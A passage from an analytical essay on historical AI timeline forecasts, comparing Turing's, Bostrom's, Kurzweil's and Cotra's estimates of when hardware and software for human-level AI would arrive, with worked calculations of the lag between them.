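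The estimate covers only the time spent writing the program, as if the sixty workers already knew what to write, and Turing knew that they didn't. In a BBC talk the next year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he compared the problem to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The author has too little paper, which stands for storage, and wouldn't know what to write even with enough of it. Turing called the shortage of paper a technical or financial problem and the ignorance a more fundamental one. McCarthy's view that programming was the real obstacle goes back at least to 1955, when he and his co-authors wrote in a proposal, quoted by Brooks, that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity".

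Turing's two schedules were also less independent than they look. Sixty workers would fill the Manchester computer's store in three days and a store of 10⁷ digits in less than six months. After that, their program would be too large for any machine to hold, and they couldn't test all of it until storage grew.

Turing gave no separate date for the storage, only his opinion that engineers would probably provide enough, so the software lag can't be calculated from his forecast. The lag would be twenty years if a store of 10⁹ digits became affordable in 1980, and zero if that happened in 2000.

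### What the child machine was meant to save

Turing wanted a quicker method than sixty programmers working for fifty years. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could write just the child's mind, which he hoped contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and teachers could supply the rest. He guessed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. One upbringing would then replace most of the 3,000 programmer-years.

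Researchers would still have to find a child machine that learned well, and Turing did not expect the first one to succeed. He proposed teaching one machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution, but hoped it would be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next change. But if each trial took fifteen years of schooling, researchers could run only three in a row within his fifty years. The method saves time only if experimenters can judge a design from its first lessons or teach many designs at once.

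Turing also noticed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one per second, a billion of them would take nearly 32 years. He therefore wanted the teacher to also be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

Turing's own experiments did not go well. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes how he tried to train an incomplete program with "pain" signals that cancelled tentative instructions and "pleasure" signals that made them permanent. He had to work on paper, and found that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

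Turing was much more cautious about a harder version of the game. In a 1952 broadcast, which Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". The stricter standard moves his forecast from about 2000 to 2052 or later.

### Bostrom's hardware dates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave reasons to expect superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He thought it would follow soon after human-level AI, so most of the paper is about when human-level AI would be possible.

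Bostrom took his low estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁴ operations per second, from Moravec. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 months, supercomputers would reach the low estimate in 2004 and the high one in 2015. If it doubled every 18 months, the dates would be 2008 and 2024.

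The usual formula for a hardware date reproduces these years to within about a year, but only if the high figure is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which is what the multiplication gives. With exactly 10¹⁷, the later pair would be 2014 and 2022. Bostrom put little trust in hardware dates that far ahead because he thought Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power, had little predictive value beyond about 2012.

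He also chose 2012 as the date by which neuroscientists might know enough about the brain for programmers to copy its methods, and called this "a wild guess". If the software is ready that year, the lag at the low estimate is 8 years with the faster doubling and 4 with the slower. At the high estimate, the software is ready 3 to 12 years before the hardware, so AI arrives with the hardware and the lag is zero.

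These dates are not quite independent, because Moravec's figure assumes efficient substitutes for groups of a thousand neurons, and programmers can't write those without knowing a lot about the brain. Bostrom wrote that this knowledge might be available by 2004 to 2008, which doesn't fit his guess of 2012. He also admitted that researchers might not learn how to write such substitutes until they had built a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron. The first human-level AI would then need something close to the high figure, so the dates of 2004 and 2008 wouldn't apply.

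### The wait for researchers to get the machine

All four hardware dates are for the world's best supercomputer, which AI researchers were unlikely to own. In 1997 the US government had ordered a $94 million machine, twice as fast as the record holder, for nuclear weapons work. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years, depending on funding, for people experimenting with general AI to get computers that matched the brain.

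The length of the delay depends on AI researchers' budgets. In ten years, the price of a given computing speed falls about a thousandfold if it halves every year, and about a hundredfold if it halves every 18 months. A full ten-year delay therefore assumes that AI researchers can spend roughly $90,000 to $900,000 on a computer when the government spends $94 million.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling time | Best supercomputer | Arrival, with software in 2012 and no wait for access | Software lag | Researchers' own machine, after ten years |
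|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2004 | 2012 | 8 years | 2014 |
| 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 2008 | 2012 | 4 years | 2018 |
| 10¹⁷ | 12 months | 2015 | 2015 | none | 2025 |
| 10¹⁷ | 18 months | 2024 | 2024 | none | 2034 |

If researchers have to wait the full ten years, the hardware arrives after the software in every row, because even the earliest hardware date, 2014, is later than 2012. The last column then gives the arrival date of human-level AI. The software lag is zero in every row when measured from the researchers' own machine, and ten years when measured from the best supercomputer. In the bottom two rows, however, the software is already finished when those ten years begin, and researchers spend all of them waiting for an affordable machine.

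Good progress on the software might also shorten the wait. Bostrom expected researchers to get their machines sooner if funders came to appreciate what human-level AI could do, and a convincing design in 2012 would have given funders a good reason to buy a bigger computer. In his later article for the journal *Futures*, he allowed only "a few years" for access. He used a slower doubling time of two years in that article, but started from a supercomputer that IBM planned for 2005, and expected the best machines to reach his high figure before 2019.

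### Why fifteen years might be enough

Bostrom gave such an early software date mainly because he thought researchers might need to learn only a little about the brain. He had a low opinion of entering knowledge by hand, as the staff of the Cyc project had been doing for over a decade. He wanted an artificial network that started like an infant's brain and learned from cameras, microphones and human teachers, much like Turing's child machine. To build it, researchers would need to know the brain's learning rules and its structure at birth.

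Bostrom guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. The most promising was Hebbian learning, which adjusts the connection between two neurons according to how active they both are. He thought that backpropagation, which adjusts connections to reduce the errors in a network's output, became too slow in networks of more than a few thousand neurons. But backpropagation is the method behind modern deep learning, as Brooks notes, so AI developers didn't have to wait for neuroscientists to find a better one.

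Bostrom worried more about the brain's structure at birth. If each mental ability relied on its own complex inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out every circuit. He argued that the cortex is more flexible than that, and that much of its specialisation comes from experience. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young brains can often make up for large injuries.

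Some neuroscientists now interpret this kind of evidence differently. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) revisit many of the classic studies and argue that empirical and conceptual problems make it doubtful that brain areas take on new functions. According to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (2026), critics think the visual cortex of blind people may be responding more strongly to inputs it always had. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* reports that tests found the ferrets' vision degraded, which makes them a weaker example than they first appear. If these critics are right, more of the brain's structure is inborn than Bostrom hoped, and researchers would have more to discover before they could copy it.

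He had two further arguments for a simple starting structure. First, the cortex looks much the same across regions and even across species. Second, humans outgrew other apes in a short evolutionary time, so evolution can't have added much detailed content to the human cortex. The second argument covers only what humans have and other apes lack, though. An ape's brain might itself be very complicated, and researchers would have to understand that part too.

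Bostrom supported the fifteen-year timeline by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier. Better instruments were also on the way, including electrodes that record from many neurons at once, improved scanners, more selective drugs and faster computers for simulations. These are good reasons to expect neuroscience to speed up, but they don't show how much remained to be discovered.

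### Understanding the brain and building one

Even if neuroscientists had learned enough by 2012, somebody would still have had to build the system. In the first version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote that in fifteen years researchers might know enough to "begin to implement" the brain's methods on a computer. His revision a year later left out the word "begin", so he seemed to be predicting more by the same date. He restored the word in the *Futures* article, where he also explained that the system would at first have only a toddler's ability to learn and would need teaching to reach adult abilities.

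At the high estimate, the lag stays at zero only if building and teaching take no more than 3 years with the faster doubling or 12 with the slower. If they take 20 years, about as long as a human upbringing, AI arrives in 2032, and the lag is 24 to 28 years at the low estimate and 8 to 17 at the high one. That date is still within the first third of the century, so Bostrom's broad forecast could still be right, although the lags would no longer be short.

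Jerry Ravetz, one of five people who commented on the *Futures* article, doubted that the software would work at all. He thought that anyone who knew how often IT systems malfunction would stop imagining machines that keep getting smarter. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that this applied mainly to traditional AI programs, which tend to stop working when something is slightly wrong. Brains work despite unreliable parts, so programs modelled on them might tolerate errors too. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that complexity makes AI impossible, but it leaves open how long the engineering would take. Bostrom conceded that software seemed the hardest part of the problem, and in the *Futures* article he had said of its timing only that everything might be ready within fifty years.

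### The postscripts

In four postscripts to the 1998 paper, Bostrom tracked hardware closely but wrote much less about software. In October 1998 he noted an order for a supercomputer that would perform 10¹³ operations per second in 2000, which was on schedule or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected and that software progress was "more difficult to quantify".

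By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than the low estimate for the brain. On that estimate, brain-scale hardware had arrived within Bostrom's predicted range of dates, and the software lag had begun. Bostrom saw rapid progress in neuroscience but no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also described the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a small column of cortex in great detail. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about a hundred times his old high estimate. That requirement would move the hardware date roughly seven to ten years later.

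In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately when he offered to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033. He said that one could also make a case against it, and that overall he gave it a probability of less than 50%.

A forecaster can reach a figure like that while thinking each part will probably be ready in time. If the hardware has a 70% chance of being ready by 2033, and the software independently has the same chance, the chance that both are ready by then is 49%. Bostrom published no such calculation, and his forecast also required a step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which would lower the chance further.

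## Kurzweil's ten-year gap and the later step to 2045

Like Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply the software for human-level AI, but he gave firmer dates. Kurzweil (2005) predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that $1,000 would buy brain-scale hardware by about 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. His best-known date, 2045, is for the "Singularity", when he thought machine intelligence would be vast enough to transform human life.

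The software lag in this forecast is the nine or ten years from 2020 to 2029 or 2030. Kurzweil expects the software to exist by then, and the remaining years to 2045 are for building more computing power. He drew this distinction as early as 2001 in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, when he corrected a critic who had put the great change at about 2020. He gave 2020 for the hardware, around 2030 for the software, and 2040 or 2050 for the singularity.

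### Hardware for $1,000 by 2020

In Kapor and Kurzweil's *By 2029 no computer* (2002), which sets out the two sides of a bet, Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations per second per connection.

The 2005 book uses a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil considered this cautious because estimates scaled up from single brain regions were lower. One was Moravec's calculation from the retina. Another came from the auditory researcher Lloyd Watts, who estimated that a program needs 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. A third estimate, based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which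 helps coordinate movement, was 10¹⁵.

A personal computer in 2005 performed about 10⁹ calculations per second, and Kurzweil's trend line reached 10¹⁶ in 2025. He arrived at the earlier date of 2020 by assuming that users would have special-purpose chips and would borrow idle computers over the Internet. He thought such chips could be a thousand times cheaper for repetitive calculations. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ much sooner.

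| What counts as affordable | Hardware date | Software lag if AI arrives in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer | about 2010 | 19 years |
| $1,000, with special chips and borrowed computers | about 2020 | 9 years |
| $1,000, with ordinary processors only | 2025 | 4 years |

The arrival date is the same in every row because Kurzweil based it on the progress of brain research. His reasoning has the parallel structure, although "a decade longer" sounds like a serial forecast. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computing than he thought, the hardware arrives about eight years later by his reckoning, in 2028. Brain researchers would still finish the software by 2029, so the lag would shrink to a year.

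Kurzweil expects the hardware in 2020 and the software in 2029, which would create a large hardware overhang. His *Scientific American* article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) predicts that the average personal computer of 2029 will match 1,000 brains.

### Where the software was to come from

Kurzweil agreed that hardware without the right software would produce only "extremely fast calculators". He wanted researchers to find the software by reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how each of its several hundred regions processes information and writing programs that do the same. His argument has four premises:

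1. Brain scanning improves exponentially. Kurzweil put the doubling time for its resolution at one year, and expected microscopic robots to scan the brain from inside its capillaries in the 2020s.
2. Researchers build working models of brain regions soon after they get the data.
3. The human genome is small, so the brain's initial design can't be too complex for engineers to handle.
4. A machine with that design can learn much faster than a child, and other machines can copy what it has learned.

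The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted that software would improve as such forecasts require. In *Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”*, Lanier (2000) objected to the belief that Moore's law improves the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He wrote that real computers break for reasons people can't always analyse, and that they are hard to improve partly because new software has to fit in with old. He also observed that, for most essential algorithms, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. For example, if the work grows with the square of the size, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle a problem only about 32 times larger.

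Kurzweil replied on Edge that software was also improving exponentially, but more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year. As evidence, he said that three or four people at his companies could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If four people now do in three months what took twelve people a year, productivity has risen twelvefold. That means it doubled about every seven years, which roughly fits his estimate.

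Kurzweil also compared speech recognition programs. In 1985, $5,000 bought one with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and by 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words. This is weaker evidence because the later program ran on a much faster computer, and the comparison doesn't separate the gains due to software from those due to hardware.

Kurzweil's own figures support much of Lanier's point. At six years per doubling, programmers become about three times as productive between 2020 and 2030, while hardware improves a thousandfold. Kurzweil's main answer was that programmers could copy the brain's methods instead of inventing their own. He thought this also dealt with the problem of scale, since the brain already works in real time with connections millions of times slower than electronic circuits.

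### Does the brain get harder to understand?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the second premise in 2011. They argued that writing the software would first require a scientific understanding of the brain, which was still at an early stage. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they also considered duplicating a brain or creating something equivalent from scratch. They concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. Kurzweil had predicted it for 2029.

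Their main reason was what they called a "complexity brake". *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes their argument that a closer look at the brain reveals more variation among its neurons, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". If so, scanners could improve every year without bringing researchers much closer to a complete model.

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen didn't seem to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms. In that book he argued that a brain region can be simpler to describe than the neurons in it. Describing a single transistor requires complicated physics, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet it repeats the same basic wiring pattern billions of times.

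Researchers at the University of Texas had used this regularity to simulate more than 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, with 300,000 connections. They trained the simulation on a task in which animals learn to blink at a tone that is followed by a puff of air. After some tuning, the simulation learned and unlearned the response much as people and animals do. When the researchers removed parts of it, the results resembled those from rabbits with a damaged cerebellum.

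This shows that the complexity brake doesn't apply equally everywhere. But Kurzweil's best examples came from regions with very uniform wiring, such as the cerebellum, or from early stages of hearing, where researchers can compare a model with the sound going in. He acknowledged that researchers had only preliminary models of two visual areas, with 36 still to model, and that the cerebral cortex was the least understood part of the brain. The cortex handles planning and most conscious thought, so it is the part a human-level machine needs most.

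### What the size of the genome proves

Kurzweil also used the genome to argue that the brain's complexity is limited. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he often pointed out that the useful information takes up less space than Microsoft Word. He put that information at 23 million bytes in 2001 and 2002, and in 2005 at 30 to 100 million, of which slightly more than half describes the brain's initial state.

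Kurzweil estimated that the connections in an adult brain contain about a million times more information than the genome. He explained that the genome specifies rules for wiring the brain, with a lot of randomness, and contact with the world then organises the connections. Engineers would therefore need to write only the rules.

At Turing's rate of a thousand binary digits a day, one programmer would take about 500 years to write 23 million bytes. Fifty programmers could finish in ten years and a hundred in five, so the typing is no obstacle. But a short program can be very hard to discover, and the genome is a set of instructions for growing cells, which doesn't explain how the finished brain thinks. The genome argument is a good reason to believe that the brain's initial design is finite and fairly compact, but it doesn't limit how long researchers will need to understand that design.

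### Education from books or from experience

Once engineers have the design, they need to educate the machine. Kurzweil's companies had spent years training one computer to recognise speech using thousands of hours of recordings, but anyone could then copy the result in seconds. He expected a human-level machine to learn basic language and then quickly read all human literature and millions of websites.

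Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur on the other side of the bet, thought that learning by reading would leave out most of what people know. In Kapor and Kurzweil, he argued that people learn mainly through experience, and that book learning only adds to this. We know what things feel and smell like, and how emotions affect our thinking, but nobody has written most of this down. A clever judge could therefore easily expose a machine that had scanned a whole library. Kapor also questioned whether human thought is only information processing. He noted that hormones regulate emotion and emotion regulates thinking, and that researchers still knew very little about how the brain and the hormonal system interact.

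Kurzweil's case relies on the judge seeing only text. He thought written language could express the full range of human thought, so a competent judge could test for it, and a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass the Turing test. The machine wouldn't need to have lived a human life, but it would have to invent a convincing one. He admitted that most people can't do this well, though some novelists can. He also expected machines to eventually have both virtual and robotic bodies.

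Even if Kapor is wrong and machines can acquire this knowledge, the time they need to acquire it could lengthen the lag. A fast computer can read faster than a person, but it can't make a real kitchen or a real conversation go a thousand times faster. If a machine had to spend twenty years among people, starting from Kurzweil's mid-2020s date for the brain models, it would finish learning in about 2045. Engineers could then copy it freely, but the first one would still have taken two decades. Kurzweil's schedule works only if text, or a simulated world that runs faster than the real one, can replace most of that experience.

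### Why ten years and not five or thirty?

The four premises make it more plausible that researchers will find the software, but Kurzweil needed another number to get a date from them. Although he knew roughly how fast scanning was improving, he didn't know how much data researchers would need to understand the remaining regions. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) similarly objects that his argument implies software will develop quickly in some sense, but that he doesn't measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware's.

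For the same growth in scanning data, the date when researchers finish modelling the brain depends heavily on how much data each region takes. Suppose the brain has 300 regions, researchers had modelled 24 of them in 2005, and scanning data doubles every year. If every region takes the same amount of data, researchers need 12.5 times as much as they had in 2005 and finish in less than four years. If each new region takes twice as much data as the previous one, which would be a severe complexity brake, they model one region a year and finish in about 2280.

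Kurzweil expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, about five years before a machine passes the Turing test in 2029 or 2030. To get from 24 regions to 300 by 2025, researchers would have to double the number modelled every five and a half years. If the remaining work still takes five years, a doubling time of four years gives a software lag of about five years, and a doubling time of eleven years gives a lag of thirty. The four premises give no reason to prefer a doubling time of five and a half years to the other two.

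Kurzweil's counts suggest that progress was slow. In 2002 he wrote that scientists had reverse engineered two dozen brain regions, and in 2005 he again wrote "a couple dozen". These are round numbers, and some new models may have improved on old ones without adding to the count. But if the number had been doubling every year, like the scanning data, it would have reached nearly 200 in 2005.

Kurzweil often compared brain research with the Human Genome Project, which seemed hopelessly slow at first but finished on time in 2003, after the speed of sequencing had doubled every year. The comparison gives reason for optimism about brain scanning. But genome researchers could estimate when they would finish because they knew roughly how many letters they had to read and how fast they expected to read them, while nobody knew how many discoveries it would take to understand the brain. The ten-year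 gap is best understood as the difference between a calculated hardware date and an informed guess about neuroscience.

### From human-level AI to 2045

After 2029, Kurzweil went back to counting computers. His calculation for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* compares the computing power that the world produces in a year with the power of all human brains:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
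2. By then the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, up from $100 billion in 2005. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's production performs 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. Ten billion people, at 10¹⁶ each, also come to 10²⁶.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second by itself, and a year's production reaches 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains.

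Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045 rather than the early 2030s, when machines would first equal humanity, because he thought equality was not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts questions why the expansion must be a billionfold. If a millionfold were enough, the date would be about four years earlier at the same rate of growth. AI Impacts also notes that he counts only the computers made in a given year, when he should count all those in use, but thinks this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

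The wait until 2045 is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's other views. He believed that a machine that reached human level would necessarily go far beyond it, because it could share knowledge instantly and redesign itself. If so, the great disruption might come soon after 2029, well before the world had built a billion times humanity's computing power.

The calculation also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second between about 2032 and 2045, which means doubling every five months. Kurzweil's higher starting figure, 10²⁰ for special-purpose chips and borrowed computers, would require doubling about every eight months. He expected such fast growth because he thought the rate of doubling would keep increasing. If the power doubled only once a year, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2052 from the higher start and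 2062 from the lower. If it doubled every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, the dates would be about 2066 and 2083.

In his 2008 article for Scientific American, Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 of computing would equal all human brains by 2055, give or take a year or two, whereas the 2005 calculation reaches that point in the mid-2040s. By the same reasoning, the Singularity should move to about 2055. But according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he kept 2045 in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and had become more confident.

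None of these changes affects the software lag. Slower hardware growth after 2029 would delay the Singularity even if human-level AI arrived when Kurzweil predicted.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002 through the Long Now Foundation. If a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins and the $20,000 stake goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Otherwise, Kapor wins and the stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

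The standard is much stricter than Turing's five-minute game. Under the rules that Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
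- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

The ranking is demanding enough that a computer could imitate a human perfectly and still fail a trial through bad luck. If the judges could only guess, the computer would have an even chance of finishing in the top two of the four, or somewhat better because ties count in its favour.

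A machine also can't win the bet until somebody organises a formal session. Kurzweil can call one before 2029, but whoever calls an early session has to provide the computer and raise the money. The Long Now Foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one. AI developers have little reason to prepare for a session. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago.

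In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim that his prediction had come true. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed.

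The bet's page listed no winner in April 2026, and the final session is not due until 2029. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus favour Kurzweil. In October 2025 they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time, in answer to Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). They were less sure when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges, a related question to which their median answer was May 2029, less than eight months before the bet's deadline.

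## Algorithmic progress as an exchange rate in the biological-anchors models

Kurzweil estimated when people could afford a computer fast enough to run a mind, then allowed about ten years for finding the program. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of finding it. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation developers would need to train a powerful enough AI model, and when they could afford that much. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so software progress brings her date forward.

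Cotra's forecast is for "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, rather than about every 25 as it does now. She told Daniel Filan (2021), in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a model able to do this might be somewhat less capable overall than a human, though better at some tasks. Her standard is therefore close to human-level AI and perhaps a little below it.

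### From a training requirement to a date

The calculation, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lays out in diagrams, has six steps:

1. Estimate the total FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra gave a probability distribution, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. Lower this requirement over time to allow for algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that it halves every two to three years.
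3. Cap the improvement, so that the halving slows down and eventually stops.
4. Project the price of computation. Cotra assumed that a dollar buys twice as much about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement.
5. Project spending on the largest training run. It starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, in about 2050.
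6. For each year, multiply the spending by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The chance that developers can afford a transformative model by then is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the result.

At Cotra's prices, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, near the middle of the distribution, is 75 million times larger, so closing the gap takes 26 doublings. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, in the middle of her range, algorithmic progress contributes 0.4 doublings a year. Falling prices and rising spending each contribute the same, for a total of 1.2, and developers can afford the training run after about 22 years, in 2047.

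If algorithms stopped improving in 2025, prices and spending would take nearly 33 years to close the same gap. The date would be 2058, or later because spending reaches its limit in about 2050. In this example, better software brings the date forward by at least 11 years.

Over the full distribution, the chance of transformative AI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her less favourable inputs gave a median of 2090 and her more favourable inputs gave 2040.

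### The anchors

Cotra based the 2020 requirement on six comparisons with biology, the "anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
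| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

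The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person grows up in about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, so the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If developers could write down a baby's learning algorithm, they might train an adult mind with that much computation. That is only about ten times what OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, and would have cost around $10 million at Cotra's prices.

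Cotra thought that figure was too low. Machine learning systems had always needed more experience than people to learn a task, and human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also thought that if a transformative model cost so little, someone would probably have built one already. She assigned much less probability to requirements that would have cost $1 million to meet in 2020, and reduced this penalty gradually to zero at $30 billion. People who expected AI within a few years objected that this nearly ruled out their view in advance. Her adjusted median for the lifetime anchor is 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the simple product. Google soon trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the simple product, and it did not transform the economy.

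For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times as much as the brain. She then estimated how many examples such a model would need and how long each would last. The length of an example, which she called the "effective horizon length", is how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word it predicts, whereas a program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes to find out whether it won.

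At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the short-horizon median of 10³² FLOP is enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of experience, or about 300 million years, while a person needs about 30 years. The neural network anchors therefore allow for machines that learn ten million times less efficiently than people, even before longer horizons increase the compute required.

### Where the delay went

Cotra thought that earlier forecasters, who typically expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, had underestimated how hard it is to find the right program once a fast enough computer exists. She expressed this difficulty as extra computation. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 30 billion times the simple lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 35 doublings, which would take 29 years at 1.2 doublings a year.

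The software lag is even longer when measured the same way as for the older forecasts. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and a price threshold of $100,000 put the hardware date at 2020 or earlier. Cotra's median arrival date of 2050 therefore implies a lag of at least 30 years, compared with about nine for Kurzweil's forecast.

In Cotra's model, the inefficiency of 2020 algorithms makes the starting compute requirement very large, which delays the forecast date, and each later improvement makes the date earlier. A forecaster who doubts that developers will find good algorithms soon can use a larger requirement, a slower rate of improvement or both.

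The starting year is not entirely clear. Cotra acknowledged that someone could have made much the same estimate in 1950 or 1960, since it depends on the brain's speed and on general results about how much data a model needs. That forecaster might have begun the yearly reductions decades earlier. She responded partly by comparing current technology with its natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes. She also made the distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction wouldn't change it much. With halvings every two and a half years, ten years of progress is a factor of 16, which is small beside 22 orders of magnitude. In the worked example, a ten-year shift would move the date by a little over three years.

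### An experiment on image recognition

Cotra took her rate of improvement mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. Their benchmark was AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that was unusually good at classifying photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's original performance, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. On the fitted trend, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

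Cotra had some other evidence. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano read Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing as suggesting halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, for two reasons. First, researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as ImageNet, but nobody had a transformative model to work on, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Second, a transformative model might need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and movement, and researchers would have to make progress on all of them to halve the total computation required.

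These were reasonable concerns, but Cotra had no measurement of how much they mattered. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". In the interview with Filan, she called her estimate of algorithmic progress "probably the worst of the three non-anchor estimates", which also included hardware prices and spending.

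The adjustment is easy to underestimate because it compounds. Over 30 years, a 16-month halving time reduces the requirement by a factor of nearly six million, while a 30-month halving time reduces it by a factor of about 4,000. In the worked example, using Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged would bring the date forward from 2047 to 2042.

### The limits on algorithmic progress

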